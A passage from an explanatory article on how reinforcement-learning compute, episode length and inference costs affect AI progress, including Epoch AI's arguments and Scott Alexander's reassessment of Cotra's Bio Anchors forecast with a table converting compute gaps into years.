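With k = 1, 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many training steps. If performance improves with the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute then brings half the gain it would bring with episodes of constant length (k = 0). The reader therefore suggested controlling episode length, and guessed that reinforcement learning would scale less badly than Ord had estimated. If training on short episodes generalizes well enough to longer tasks, developers can keep episodes short for longer and avoid some of the extra compute that Ord describes.

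Another commenter applied the exchange rate to xAI's Grok 4, whose finished version probably had at least 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning as the version that came out of pretraining. By that rule, the pretrained version could match the finished one by thinking for 100 times as long. The experiments with "Wait" make this unlikely, since models that have not learned to use extra tokens often repeat themselves. The rule may apply to small changes in a model that already reasons well, but not to the training that taught it to reason.

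Epoch AI accepts that inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already sometimes solve, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful. But it disputes how long the cost of inference will remain a burden. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, as models become smaller, write more concisely and run on better chips. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the total cost fell about threefold over those eight months.

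Epoch AI also considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slopes. In one study at much smaller scales, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. If that difference held for the largest models, it would by itself close the gap Ord found.

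Falling prices help users more than developers who train on long tasks. Someone who wants a fixed task done can wait a year and pay a fraction of the price. A developer training on the longest tasks its model can do has to use its newest and usually most expensive model, and those tasks keep getting longer. The time horizon METR measures grew about sixfold a year between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which could offset most of a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in price. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and may perform better on benchmarks than in use, so the measured fall in price may be overstated.

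### How much the horizon mattered to Cotra's forecast

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander judged that the choice of horizons in Cotra's forecast had made little difference. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, which he considers too late. He attributes the error mainly to her underestimating algorithmic progress, which lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. She expected it to raise efficiency by about 30% a year, but the later estimate he cites is 200%. Combined with growth in spending and cheaper chips, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected.

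Alexander gives two reasons why the horizon mattered less. Cotra's highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out, so using only the estimate based on a human-sized brain and a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. The forecast also spanned about twelve orders of magnitude of compute, and exponential growth closes even a large gap in a few years.

Converting the gaps into years makes his claim easier to judge:

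| Difference in compute | Years at 3.6-fold annual growth | Years at 10.7-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 45-fold (the illustration) | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 million-fold (Cotra's short and long versions) | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| A trillion-fold (the whole span) | 21.6 | 11.7 |

The error in the growth rate shifts the date by about ten years over the whole span. Choosing the long-horizon version over the short-horizon one shifts it by nearly 13 years at the rate Cotra expected, and by about seven at the later rate. The choice of horizon had little effect on her forecast because she averaged over the possibilities, but it would have had a large effect on the forecast of someone confident in either extreme.

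The two explanations may also overlap. A better curriculum or a reward for partial progress reduces the compute needed to learn a long task, and a forecaster could count that reduction either as a shorter horizon or as algorithmic progress. Cotra expected researchers to find ways to shorten the effective horizon over time, and wrote that a more accurate version of her model would make short horizons more likely in later years.

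The horizon matters more for planning a training run now than for forecasting dates. A 45-fold difference in compute may correspond to only 19 months of progress, but it can determine whether a developer can afford the run this year.
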